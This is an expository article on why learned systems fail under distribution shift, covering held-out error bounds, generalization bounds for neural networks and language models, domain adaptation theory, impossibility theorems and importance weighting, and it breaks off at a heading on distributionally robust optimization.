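# Why learned systems fail outside their training environment, and which theoretical guarantees still hold there

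## What a learning guarantee promises and what it assumes

Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules. Engineers collect inputs with known answers, called labels, such as photographs tagged "cat" or "dog". They then run a training algorithm that adjusts a predictor until its answers match most of the labels. Learned systems now analyze medical scans, transcribe speech and write text. But a system that works well on data like its training data can do badly on data that differ only a little.

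Learning theory is the branch of mathematics that studies when a system that succeeds on the examples it has seen will also succeed on new ones. Its results are guarantees, meaning proved statements that some measure of the system's behaviour stays within a bound whenever stated assumptions hold. When a guarantee fails in practice, the cause is usually a false assumption rather than a faulty proof, so this section goes through the simplest guarantee step by step.

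### The simplest guarantee

A distribution gives the probability of each combination of input and label. A system learns from examples drawn from the training distribution, and in use it receives examples drawn from the deployment distribution. A predictor's risk under a distribution is its expected loss on examples drawn from that distribution. For a classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list, the loss is usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the risk is the error rate.

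Nobody can compute the risk directly, because nobody has the whole distribution. Ordinary training instead minimizes the average loss on the training data, a strategy the textbook section *Environment and Distribution Shift* calls by its standard name, empirical risk minimization. That average tends to underestimate the risk, because training chose the predictor to make it small. Engineers therefore measure the error on a held-out set, which is labelled data kept out of training.

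How far can the measured error be from the true one? Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, builds the theory up from Hoeffding's inequality, which answers this. Suppose the predictor's true error is $p$ and the $n$ held-out examples are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed: every example comes separately from one fixed distribution). Each example scores 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, so the measured error $\hat p$ is the average of $n$ flips of a coin with bias $p$. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far such an average strays:

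$$\Pr\left[\,|\hat p - p| \ge \epsilon\,\right] \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}.$$

Set the right-hand side equal to $\delta$, the chance of failure one is willing to accept, and solve for $\epsilon$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With $n = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is $\sqrt{\ln 40 / 20{,}000} \approx 0.0136$, or about 1.4 percentage points. A classifier that gets 3.8% of 10,000 held-out examples wrong therefore has a true error between 2.4% and 5.2%, unless the held-out set is among the at most 5% of samples for which the bound fails. Halving the margin requires four times as many held-out examples.

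The formula contains nothing about how the predictor works, how many parameters it has or what the data look like. A network with a billion weights gets the same margin as a rule of thumb. The assumptions carry all the load:

- The examples are independent. Ten thousand frames from twenty videos are not ten thousand independent examples, and the effective number may be much closer to twenty.
- They all come from one distribution, and $p$ is the error under that distribution. The inequality has no content about any other.
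- Someone fixed the predictor before looking at the held-out data. If engineers try a hundred tuned versions and keep the best scorer, the margin no longer holds as written.
- The loss has a known range, here 0 to 1.
- The 95% refers to the draw of the held-out set. It is not a confidence in any single answer. And because $p$ is an average, a predictor can satisfy the bound while getting one rare kind of input wrong every time.

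### A shift that violates no theorem

Suppose the inputs come from two groups, which might be two hospitals or two dialects. Group A supplies 90% of the training data and the predictor errs on 2% of it. Group B supplies the other 10%, and there the predictor errs on 20%. The risk is

$$0.9 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 20\% = 3.8\%.$$

If we deploy the same predictor where the groups are equally common, the risk becomes $0.5 \times 2\% + 0.5 \times 20\% = 11\%$, nearly three times as high. The predictor's parameters and its error within each group are unchanged. Hoeffding's bound still holds, because it applies to the error under the 90/10 mix, which is still 3.8%.

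A different predictor with 3.8% error in both groups would have the same held-out score, and its error would stay at 3.8% for any mix of the groups. When a training procedure can return either predictor, researchers call this underspecification. Scoring the groups separately would distinguish the two predictors, but the estimates would be less precise. Only about 1,000 of the 10,000 held-out examples come from group B, so the margin on group B's error alone is 4.3 points.

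Distribution shift is any difference between the training and deployment distributions. *Environment and Distribution Shift* classifies shifts by which part of the joint distribution of the input $x$ and the label $y$ changes.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, $P(x)$, changes, while the rule from input to label, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. A classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and tested on cartoons faces covariate shift. The two-group example is also covariate shift, provided the correct label for a given input does not depend on the mix of groups.

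Under label shift, $P(y)$ changes while $P(x \mid y)$, the distribution of inputs for each label, stays the same. For example, a disease may become more common without its symptoms changing. The assumption is natural when the label causes the input.

Concept shift means that $P(y \mid x)$ itself changes. The textbook's example is the name for a soft drink, which varies across the United States. Diagnostic criteria for mental illness also change over the years.

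Some assumption of this sort is unavoidable. If the inputs stayed the same but every label flipped, so that cats were labelled "dog" and dogs were labelled "cat", unlabelled data from the new environment would look identical to the old inputs. No algorithm could detect the change from that data, let alone adapt to it.

### Four ways a true theorem can fail to describe a deployed system

The distribution may differ, as in the two-group case. The textbook gives a starker example of a startup developing a blood test for a disease that mainly affects older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the startup took its healthy controls from students on a university campus. A classifier could separate those two pools almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet. A held-out set from the same pools would have confirmed the score, with a valid Hoeffding margin, but the score would have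 been almost useless for predicting performance on real patients. Deployment alone can also change the distribution. If a lender finds that applicants in Oxford shoes tend to repay their loans and starts approving on that basis, more applicants will wear Oxfords to get approved.

The algorithm used in practice may not be the one in the proof. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) discusses an analysis of stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks, which adjusts the weights slightly after each small batch of examples. For the kind of optimization problem that neural networks pose, the analysis allowed only a very few passes over the data, but practitioners routinely make many. The held-out bound avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how the predictor was produced, but it covers only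 the exact predictor that was measured. If the model is later compressed, or the software that prepares its inputs changes, the bound doesn't cover the new system.

A theorem bounds only the loss it is stated for, which may not reflect what matters in practice. Zero-one loss, for example, counts a missed tumour and a false alarm as equal. For language models, the usual loss measures how badly the model predicts the next fragment of text, whereas a user wants a correct answer. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) warn in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* that their bounds may not capture things such as bias.

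Finally, a bound can be true but too loose to be useful. For example, a guarantee that the error is at most 100% holds for every classifier. Theorists call such a bound vacuous, and they also use the word for any bound no lower than the error rate of random guessing.

### Vacuous and non-vacuous bounds

Vacuous bounds come up mostly when theorists try to do without a held-out set. They want to explain why fitting the training data should lead to low error on new data at all, so they compute the guarantee from the training data. But training picks the predictor after seeing those data, so the guarantee has to hold for every predictor it might have picked. For a finite class $\mathcal{H}$ of candidates, one adds up the failure probabilities of all of them, and the margin in Zhao's derivation becomes

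$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{H}| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The term $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$ accounts for the learner's choice among the hypotheses in $\mathcal{H}$, and for a neural network it is enormous. One of the networks in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a small version of the Inception image classifier, has 1,649,402 parameters. At 32 bits each, $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$ is about 36.6 million. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the margin is about 19, or 1,900 percentage points above the training error. Since an error rate cannot exceed 100%, the theorem guarantees nothing about this network.

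Classical capacity measures improve on this count. The best known is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of predictors can label in every possible way. Even so, Zhao notes, the resulting bounds are informative only when there are at least about as many examples as parameters, and many deep networks have far more parameters than examples.

Zhang and colleagues showed that refining this kind of counting would not be enough. They trained the small Inception network on CIFAR-10 with its real labels, then again with the same settings but every label replaced by a random one. It fitted the training set perfectly both times. On test images it scored 85.75% with the real labels and 9.78% with the random ones, about what guessing gives with ten classes. A bound that depends only on the architecture, the training method and the number of examples must be the same for both runs.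 To hold for the random labels, it must allow a gap of about 90 points between training and test accuracy. It is therefore too loose to guarantee the gap of about 14 points seen with the real labels. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 categories, a bigger network still fitted 95.2% of about a million random labels.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random-label experiment rules out the idea that training reaches only simple functions, which would make the class effectively small whatever its nominal size. An effectively simple class could not have fitted the random labels, so training error would have been high.

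We can avoid this problem by making the bound depend on the predictor that training actually found. Before seeing any data, we assign each possible predictor $h$ a prior probability $P(h)$, giving more to those with short descriptions. Then $\ln(1/P(h))$ replaces $\ln|\mathcal{H}|$ in the bound, and for a network that compresses to $C$ bits this term is little more than $C \ln 2$. A network that compresses well therefore gets a decent bound even if its architecture could have memorized noise. PAC-Bayes bounds, which combine "probably approximately correct" guarantees with a prior, generalize this idea.

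Lotfi and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models this way, but the bounds were weak. For a heavily compressed version of GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model, they proved that at most 96.41% of its next-token predictions are wrong (a token is a word or a piece of one). Guessing would get 99.99% wrong. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text, and the bound for the ordinary GPT-2, which predicts far better, was vacuous.

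Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, treated each token, rather than each document, as a data point. This let them use much less compression and obtain bounds for LLaMA2-70B, a model in practical use. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, refined the method and found that the bounds improve as models grow. In their worked example, the guaranteed loss is about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information) above a training loss of roughly 2, while random guessing would give a loss of about 11. These token-level bounds keep each context from the training text fixed and resample only the next token, so they do not directly cover new documents.

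Work from 2026 gets closer to the measured figures. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, compressing the update to the weights into very few bits. Their guaranteed accuracy is within 6–11% of what the compressed model achieved. The bound for GPT-2 Small in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) is more fragile. It becomes vacuous when the calibration sample shrinks from 200,000 to 32,000, while the bound for the larger Gemma-2B remains non-vacuous.

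The preprint *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) reports a bound of 8.78% on the error of an image classifier with 4.2 million parameters, where a classical bound gives 946.8%. The network's error on 10,000 held-out images was 0.82%. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to those images gives a bound of about 2.2% with far less work. Holding out data is therefore still the better way to estimate error under the training distribution. The newer bounds are useful mainly for explaining why large networks generalize.

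These bounds also don't account for distribution shift. Zhu and colleagues write that theirs apply only when the deployment distribution matches the training distribution. If labelled data from the new environment is available and wasn't used to choose the model, the compression penalty drops out of their bound and a Hoeffding term remains. The result is the held-out guarantee, applied to the new environment.

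### Brittleness

Engineers call a system brittle if it loses a lot of performance after a change in conditions that users would consider small. People often complain that deep networks are brittle in this sense. In *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, Lohn (2020) separated brittleness into two properties, working very well within some limits and breaking readily beyond them, and argued that deep networks have neither.

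Lohn compared error rates with the safety levels industries use to certify critical equipment. The best ImageNet classifiers of the time still failed more than once in a hundred uses. A classifier that handles ten images a second would need an accuracy of 0.99999997 to meet even aviation's lowest level, one failure per thousand hours. The most critical aircraft functions must fail no more than about once in a billion hours. Lohn grants that redundant parts can make a system more reliable than its components, but the gap is several orders of magnitude. Testing is also difficult, because showing with 95% confidence that an error rate is below one in a million takes about three million independent trials without a mistake.

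For the second half, Lohn altered a thousand ImageNet images in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and blocked-out patches, at ten strengths each. He ran five standard networks on them without retraining. Accuracy mostly declined gradually. Under Gaussian blur, it fell roughly in a line and then levelled off well above chance. Lohn also cites published results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recognizer, which got 3.1% of words wrong on one set of read news text (compared with 5.0% for people), 22.9% on Indian-accented English (22.2% for people) and 21.6% on real noisy recordings (11.8% for people).

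The half about reliability seems solid for the systems he examined, but the half about gradual decline is weaker. Some of his own curves dropped suddenly, and he ran no human comparison on the altered images. Averages can also mislead, because accuracy over a thousand images can fall smoothly even when the answer on each image changes abruptly. Most importantly, his alterations degrade the picture gradually, and many shifts don't. *Environment and Distribution Shift* describes a company that added images from a game engine to the training data of a roadside detector for self-driving cars. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture, and the detector learned to recognize that texture. It did very well on test images from the engine but performed disastrously in a real car.

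## What can be proved about error in a new environment

Held-out data can bound a predictor's error under the training distribution. To bound its error under a different deployment distribution, we have to assume some connection between the two. Domain adaptation is the study of such connections. In its standard setting, the learner gets labelled examples from the training distribution but only unlabelled inputs from the deployment distribution. A hospital that has just bought a diagnostic system, for example, has plenty of its own scans but no confirmed diagnoses for them.

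### A bound that needs only a bounded loss

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. "The predictor makes a mistake" is an event, and under zero-one loss its probability is the risk. So the risk cannot change by more than the total variation distance:

$$|R_{\text{dep}}(h) - R_{\text{tr}}(h)| \le \mathrm{TV}(P_{\text{tr}}, P_{\text{dep}}).$$

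Here $R_{\text{tr}}(h)$ and $R_{\text{dep}}(h)$ are the risks of the predictor $h$ under the training and deployment distributions. The inequality holds for any loss between 0 and 1 and any kind of shift.

In the two-group example, group B's share rises from 10% to 50%. If the groups don't overlap, the largest change in any event's probability is 0.4, so the distance is 0.4. The bound on deployment risk is therefore 3.8% + 40% = 43.8%, while the true risk is 11%. The groups' error rates differ by 18 points, so the risk actually rises by 0.4 × 18 = 7.2 points. The bound uses 100 points in place of 18, which would require the predictor to be always right on group A and always wrong on group B. The training risk of 3.8% rules this out, because even if every mistake fell in group B, the error rate there would be 38% and the deployment risk 19%.

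Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, gives a version that adds the distance between the input distributions to the average difference between the labelling rules. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a similar bound, with a distance twice as large, and give two reasons why it is not very useful. The distance counts differences on events unrelated to the mistakes a given kind of predictor can make, and nobody can estimate it reliably from samples of arbitrary distributions. For example, two batches of photographs from the same camera will have no image in common, so a naive estimate would put the distance at its maximum of 1 even though the distributions are identical.

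### The domain adaptation bound

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues get around both problems by looking only at differences that matter to a chosen class $\mathcal{H}$ of predictors, such as all networks with a given architecture. They treat problems with two labels. For two predictors $h$ and $h'$, let $\mathrm{dis}_{\text{tr}}(h,h')$ be the share of training inputs on which they give different answers, and define $\mathrm{dis}_{\text{dep}}(h,h')$ in the same way for deployment inputs. The discrepancy is the most that this share can change for any pair in the class:

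$$\mathrm{disc} = \sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}} |\mathrm{dis}_{\text{dep}}(h,h') - \mathrm{dis}_{\text{tr}}(h,h')|.$$

The bound also needs a number $\lambda$, the smallest combined error of any single predictor on both distributions:

$$\lambda = \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \left[R_{\text{tr}}(h) + R_{\text{dep}}(h)\right].$$

Let $h^*$ be the predictor that achieves this minimum. The proof takes three steps.

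1. Wherever $h$ is wrong on a deployment input, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree. So $R_{\text{dep}}(h) \le R_{\text{dep}}(h^*) + \mathrm{dis}_{\text{dep}}(h,h^*)$.
2. By the definition of the discrepancy, $\mathrm{dis}_{\text{dep}}(h,h^*) \le \mathrm{dis}_{\text{tr}}(h,h^*) + \mathrm{disc}$.
3. On a training input, $h$ and $h^*$ can disagree only if at least one of them is wrong. So $\mathrm{dis}_{\text{tr}}(h,h^*) \le R_{\text{tr}}(h) + R_{\text{tr}}(h^*)$.

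Chaining the three together, the two risks of $h^*$ add up to $\lambda$, and

$$R_{\text{dep}}(h) \le R_{\text{tr}}(h) + \mathrm{disc} + \lambda.$$

In the two-group example, suppose the class includes the alternative predictor with 3.8% error in both groups. Then $\lambda$ is at most 7.6%. The discrepancy depends on how well the class can tell the groups apart. If every pair of predictors has disagreement rates in the two groups that are within 25 points of each other, the discrepancy is at most 0.4 × 25 = 10 points, and the bound is 21.4%. But if some pair agrees on all of group A and disagrees on all of group B, the discrepancy is 40 points and the bound is 51.4%, which is worse than the total variation bound. Large neural networks can usually separate the groups this way if the group is recognizable from the input.

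The discrepancy doesn't depend on labels, so we can estimate it from unlabelled data by training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. The classifier must have the form "these two members of $\mathcal{H}$ disagree". In the two-group example, the best classifier assigns group A to training and group B to deployment. It misclassifies 10% of the training inputs and 50% of the deployment inputs, and one minus the sum of those rates is 0.4. If no such classifier beats chance, the rates sum to 1 and the discrepancy is zero.

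In practice the estimate has two weaknesses. Finding the best classifier is computationally intractable for most classes, and a mediocre one understates the discrepancy, which turns the guarantee into a guess. Sampling error also adds a term,

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2m) + \ln(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension of the class and $m$ the number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution. With $d = 10$, which is tiny by modern standards, and 95% confidence, 10,000 inputs from each side leave a margin of 57 percentage points. A million leave 7.

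$\lambda$ includes an error rate on deployment labels, which unlabelled data cannot reveal. In the earlier example of swapped cat and dog labels, the discrepancy is zero, but any predictor that is right about a training photograph is wrong about the same photograph in deployment, so its two risks sum to 1 and $\lambda = 1$. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) tabulates the known bounds, and 16 of the 24 entries contain a term that nobody can estimate from the available data.

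The bound has also encouraged researchers to train networks whose internal features look the same on both distributions. This drives the discrepancy between the features to zero, but it can raise $\lambda$. Suppose the training photographs show cats and dogs by day, the deployment photographs show them at night, and both animals are equally common. A network could give daytime cats the same features as night-time dogs, and daytime dogs the same features as night-time cats. The features would match and the training error would be zero, but every answer at night would be wrong. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a formal counterexample of this kind. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) adds that the usual justification assumes fixed features and so leaves out the information lost in making them match.

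Even a few labeled examples from deployment help. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues analyze a learner that minimizes $\alpha$ times its error on the deployment examples plus $1-\alpha$ times its error on the training examples. That weighted error differs from the deployment risk by at most $(1-\alpha)(\mathrm{disc} + \lambda)$. Raising $\alpha$ lowers this limit but makes the learner depend more on the small deployment sample. With the best choice of $\alpha$, their bound on deployment risk is never worse than the one for using the deployment labels alone. On a sentiment classification task, intermediate values of $\alpha$ also worked better than using either source alone or weighting all examples equally.

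### Two worlds that look the same to the learner

Could a cleverer algorithm do without $\lambda$? A short argument shows that it could not, at least without some other assumption.

Suppose 30% of deployment inputs lie in a region that never appears in training. Consider two worlds that are identical except that every input in this region has the label 0 in world 1 and the label 1 in world 2. The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled deployment inputs, and both have the same distribution in the two worlds. So it produces the same predictor in both (or, if it uses randomness, the same distribution over predictors).

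Any answer the predictor gives on an input in the region is wrong in exactly one of the two worlds. Its error rates in the two worlds therefore sum to at least 30%, so its expected error is at least 15% in at least one of them. More data of the same kind doesn't help. Assuming covariate shift doesn't help either, because in each world a single labelling rule fits both the training and the deployment data.

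The region doesn't have to be absent from the training distribution. If one input in a million falls there, a training set of 10,000 examples has a 99% chance of containing none from it.

### Shifts that look harmless

In that example, an engineer could at least notice the 30% of unfamiliar inputs. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows that the problem can remain when the inputs look almost unchanged. For any tolerance $\epsilon$, the paper constructs training and deployment input distributions whose discrepancy is at most $\epsilon$. For every learning algorithm and sample size, some labelling of the deployment inputs respects covariate shift and gives the algorithm an error of at least 50%, with probability at least 50%.

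The construction uses 2,000 evenly spaced points on a line. The training distribution is uniform over the odd-numbered points, and the deployment distribution is uniform over the even-numbered ones. The class consists of threshold rules, which output 1 below some point and 0 above it. Two thresholds disagree only on the interval between them, where the numbers of odd and even points differ by at most one, so the discrepancy is at most 1/1,000. All the training labels are 0. The deployment labels might be all 0 or all 1, and the learner cannot tell which. The argument from the previous example therefore applies to all the deployment inputs instead of 30% of them.

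A class that could separate odd points from even ones would detect this shift, but its discrepancy would then be 1 and the domain adaptation bound would be useless. A low discrepancy is reassuring only if we also have some reason to think that $\lambda$ is small.

The paper's other theorem assumes a small $\lambda$ instead of a small discrepancy, and learning can still fail just as badly. Suppose the training inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with label 1 up to 0.85, label 0 from there to 0.95, and label 1 above that. All the deployment inputs lie above 0.95. Ordinary training picks the threshold at 0.85, predicting 1 below it and 0 above it, which is wrong on only 5% of the training data but on every deployment input.

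An alternative is re-weighting, which gives more weight to training examples that resemble the deployment inputs. In *Domain Adaptation*, Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009) extended the discrepancy to general loss functions and proposed choosing the weights that minimize it. Here, re-weighting means learning from the examples above 0.95 and answering 1.

Re-weighting makes no mistakes if the deployment labels are all 1 and gets everything wrong if they are all 0, while ordinary training does the opposite. In either case some threshold does well on both distributions ($\lambda$ is 10% in the all-1 case and 5% in the all-0 case), but the learner isn't given that threshold. The all-0 case as it stands violates the covariate shift assumption, because training inputs above 0.95 have the label 1. Interleaving odd and even points in that interval removes the conflict and gives the theorem.

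A small discrepancy and a small $\lambda$ together are enough, even for ordinary training. The covariate shift assumption cannot replace either condition and adds nothing when both hold, although people often invoke it as if it were what makes adaptation possible. On its own, it constrains the labels only at inputs that occur under both distributions, and a learner benefits only if those inputs turn up in its samples. There are about $10^{236}$ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, so two realistic samples may well have none in common. In that case, covariate shift is compatible with any labels on the deployment sample.

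*On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David and Urner, 2012) proves that the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even under strong assumptions. The theorem assumes covariate shift, a very close relationship between the two distributions, and a small class containing a predictor that labels the deployment data perfectly. In ordinary learning, a small class needs only a modest sample however many possible inputs there are, so these assumptions are not enough to carry that guarantee over to a new environment.

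In some settings, however, most of the large sample can consist of unlabelled deployment inputs, and the number of labels needed falls to what ordinary learning requires. Unlabelled data from the new environment then provably helps, which matters because it is often cheap to collect.

### Recent refinements

*Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, 2026) keeps $\lambda$ and removes the training error term instead.

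The old bound is loose when labels are noisy. Suppose the label is 1 with probability 90% whatever the input, and the class contains only "always 1" and "always 0". The best predictor, "always 1", has an error of 10%. If there is no shift, the discrepancy is zero, but $\lambda$ is 20% because it counts that 10% error twice. The bound for "always 1" is then 30%, although its actual error is 10%.

Stavropoulos asks for a predictor $h$ that satisfies a different condition, called shift multiaccuracy. For every $f$ in the class, $h$ should disagree with $f$ on deployment inputs no more often than $f$ is wrong on training data, give or take a small $\epsilon$:

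$$\mathrm{dis}_{\text{dep}}(h,f) \le R_{\text{tr}}(f) + \epsilon.$$

Every term can be estimated without deployment labels. Now apply the condition to $h^*$, the predictor with the smallest combined error:

$$R_{\text{dep}}(h) \le R_{\text{dep}}(h^*) + \mathrm{dis}_{\text{dep}}(h,h^*) \le R_{\text{dep}}(h^*) + R_{\text{tr}}(h^*) + \epsilon = \lambda + \epsilon.$$

Known algorithms can find a predictor that meets the corresponding condition on the training inputs, although the predictor may have to be randomized. Moving to the deployment inputs adds at most a discrepancy term to the bound. The final bound is $\lambda + \mathrm{disc} + \epsilon$, which does not include the training error.

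In the noisy example, this lowers the bound from 30% to 20% but makes the predictor worse. To satisfy the condition for both members of the class, $h$ has to answer 0 about 10% of the time. If it does so at random, its error is 18%, while "always 1" would be wrong only 10% of the time. So a tighter bound doesn't necessarily mean a better predictor. Stavropoulos also uses the condition to analyze learners that may refuse to predict, but $\lambda$ remains in the error bound there too.

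*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) examines how to measure concept shift when some deployment inputs never occur in training. Earlier bounds average the difference between the training and deployment labelling rules over one of the input distributions. But if a hospital has treated only adults, its data define no labelling rule for newborns. Any rule could be chosen for them, and the measured concept shift would depend on that choice.

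Their solution is to compare labels at neighbouring inputs instead of identical ones. They use optimal transport, which pairs the training distribution with the deployment distribution so that the average distance between partners is as small as possible. An added entropy term makes the pairing unique. Covariate shift is then the cost of the pairing, $S_{\text{cov}}$, and concept shift is the average difference between the label distributions of paired inputs, $S_{\text{cpt}}$. Both are well defined even if the two sets of inputs don't overlap. The expected loss rises by at most

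$$L_h L'_\ell \, S_{\text{cov}} + L_\ell \, S_{\text{cpt}},$$

where $L_h$ limits how fast the predictor's output can change as its input moves, and $L_\ell$ and $L'_\ell$ do the same for the loss as the label and the output change.

The constants can be large. For cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers, $L'_\ell$ is 100 when predicted probabilities are kept between 1% and 99%, and that is before multiplying by $L_h$. Estimating $S_{\text{cpt}}$ takes labelled deployment data, so the impossibility theorems still apply. Anyone with those labels could measure the deployment error directly with the held-out bound. The method seems more useful for diagnosis, because it separates the part of the shift due to the inputs from the part due to the labels.

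### Is training on the deployment distribution always best?

Pérez-Guijarro (2025), in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, proves that identical training and test distributions are not always best for efficient learners, meaning those that run in polynomial time. This contrasts with the results so far, in which any difference between the two distributions was harmful. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and much of cryptography depends on them.

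Pérez-Guijarro's construction gives each possible labelling rule a secret key of $n$ bits. Anyone who knows the key can compute the labels easily, but an efficient learner without it cannot tell them from random bits. The construction then changes the rule on just $n$ of the $2^n$ possible inputs, so that the labels of those inputs give the key.

Suppose deployment inputs are uniform over all $2^n$ possibilities. With $n = 100$, the chance that a training example from this distribution is a special input is less than one in $10^{28}$. An efficient learner trained on examples from this distribution does barely better than guessing. If the training examples are all special inputs, about 500 are enough to reveal every bit of the key, and the learner can then label every input.

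Pérez-Guijarro notes that the example depends on a few inputs being far more informative than the rest, and leaves open whether more natural cases exist. The effect also disappears without the limit on computing time, because a modest number of deployment examples would then determine the rule. The result therefore gives little reason to avoid collecting data from the environment where a system will work.

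The example does clarify the two-worlds argument, though. Almost every deployment input lies outside the training data, but the learner still succeeds because it is given in advance the fact that the labels of the special inputs determine all the others. No two possible worlds can therefore agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. Unfamiliar inputs are a problem only when several possible worlds still fit the training data and disagree about how to label those inputs.

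### Worst cases and real environments

The impossibility theorems apply to every algorithm, including those not yet invented. If a vendor claims that a system will work in any new environment after seeing only unlabelled data from it, we can reject the claim without testing the system. Any such guarantee must rest on a further assumption, so it is useful to ask whether that assumption is true of the environment at hand.

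But the theorems don't assign probabilities to the worlds they construct. In the 30% example, both labellings of the unseen region are possible, but one may be far more plausible. A learner that chooses the more plausible one could have low error almost everywhere it is deployed without contradicting the theorem. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues remark that adaptation clearly works in practice for animals, people and machines. They conclude that some similarity between the training and deployment environments must explain these successes, and they call for formal assumptions about that similarity that an expert in the application could judge. No proof can establish how often real environments resemble the odd and even points, because that is an empirical question.

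## Guarantees for a stated family of changes

The impossibility theorems rule out guarantees for arbitrary new environments, but not guarantees for changes specified in advance. Importance weighting covers changes in the frequencies of inputs. Distributionally robust optimization covers any deployment distribution in a set that the engineer specifies. Invariance methods search for relations that hold in several training environments and assume that they will hold in the next one. Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels instead of a single label, and statisticians have extended its guarantee to some kinds of shift. Each method has a drawback, usually that it needs more data or reduces accuracy.

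### Importance weighting

Importance weighting is the standard correction for covariate shift. It gives each training example the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{p_{\text{dep}}(x)}{p_{\text{tr}}(x)},$$

where $p_{\text{tr}}$ and $p_{\text{dep}}$ are the densities of the inputs in training and deployment. An input that is five times as common in deployment gets a weight of 5. Under covariate shift the labelling rule stays the same, so the predictor's expected loss at any given input, $\ell_h(x)$, stays the same too. Therefore

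$$R_{\text{dep}}(h) = \int p_{\text{dep}}(x)\,\ell_h(x)\,dx = \int p_{\text{tr}}(x)\,w(x)\,\ell_h(x)\,dx.$$

The last expression is an average over the training distribution, so we can estimate it from labelled examples we already have. In the two-group example, group A gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and group B a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The weighted risk is 0.9 × 0.56 × 2% + 0.1 × 5 × 20% = 11%, which is the true deployment risk.

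We can use the weights to evaluate a finished predictor, or to train a new one by minimizing the weighted average loss. But they don't help us choose between networks that fit every training label, because all such networks have zero weighted training error whatever the weights are.

The price is a noisier estimate, because a few heavily weighted examples dominate it. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give a common rule of thumb for the effective sample size:

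$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}.$$

With 9,000 examples from group A and 1,000 from group B, this comes to 3,600. The rule ignores where the mistakes fall. Here most of them fall in the heavily weighted group, so the weighted estimate is about as noisy as one from only 2,000 labelled deployment examples. Hoeffding's provable margin for 10,000 examples also grows from 1.4 percentage points to 6.8, because weighted losses range from 0 to 5 instead of 0 to 1.

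The weights are usually unknown, so Tibshirani and colleagues estimate them by training a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. If the two samples are equally large and the classifier gives an input a probability $\hat p$ of coming from deployment, the estimated weight is $\hat p/(1-\hat p)$. For an input from group B, the correct probability is 5/6, which gives the weight of 5.

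This works best when inputs have few dimensions. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) consider it infeasible to estimate the ratio directly for language-model prompts, even with state-of-the-art classifiers (*Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*).

An input that occurs in deployment but never in training has infinite weight. Suppose a third group, C, makes up 10% of deployment inputs and is absent from training, while A and B make up 45% each. The weights for A and B are now 0.5 and 4.5, and the weighted average is 0.45 × 2% + 0.45 × 20% = 9.9%. This figure leaves out group C, whose error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the true risk could be anything from 9.9% to 19.9%. The only warning sign is that the weights average 0.9 instead of 1, and we lose even that sign if we know the weights only up to a constant factor and rescale them to average 1.

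Large finite weights are nearly as bad. Suppose one training example in 10,000 comes from group C, and each such example has a weight of 1,000. A training set of 10,000 then has a 37% chance of containing no examples from group C. If it contains exactly one, the effective sample size is about 100, and the estimate moves by 10 percentage points depending on whether the predictor gets that example right.

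A common remedy is to cap the weights. When Tibshirani and colleagues used random forests (classifiers that combine many decision trees), about 2% of the estimated probabilities were exactly 1, which would have made the corresponding weights infinite. They limited the probabilities to between 1% and 99%, so no weight could exceed 99. But capped weights are not the true ratios, so the proof no longer applies.

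*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that standard covariate shift also assumes the deployment distribution is fixed in advance, independently of the training data. This assumption fails for the lender whose applicants start wearing Oxford shoes.

### Distributionally robust optimization

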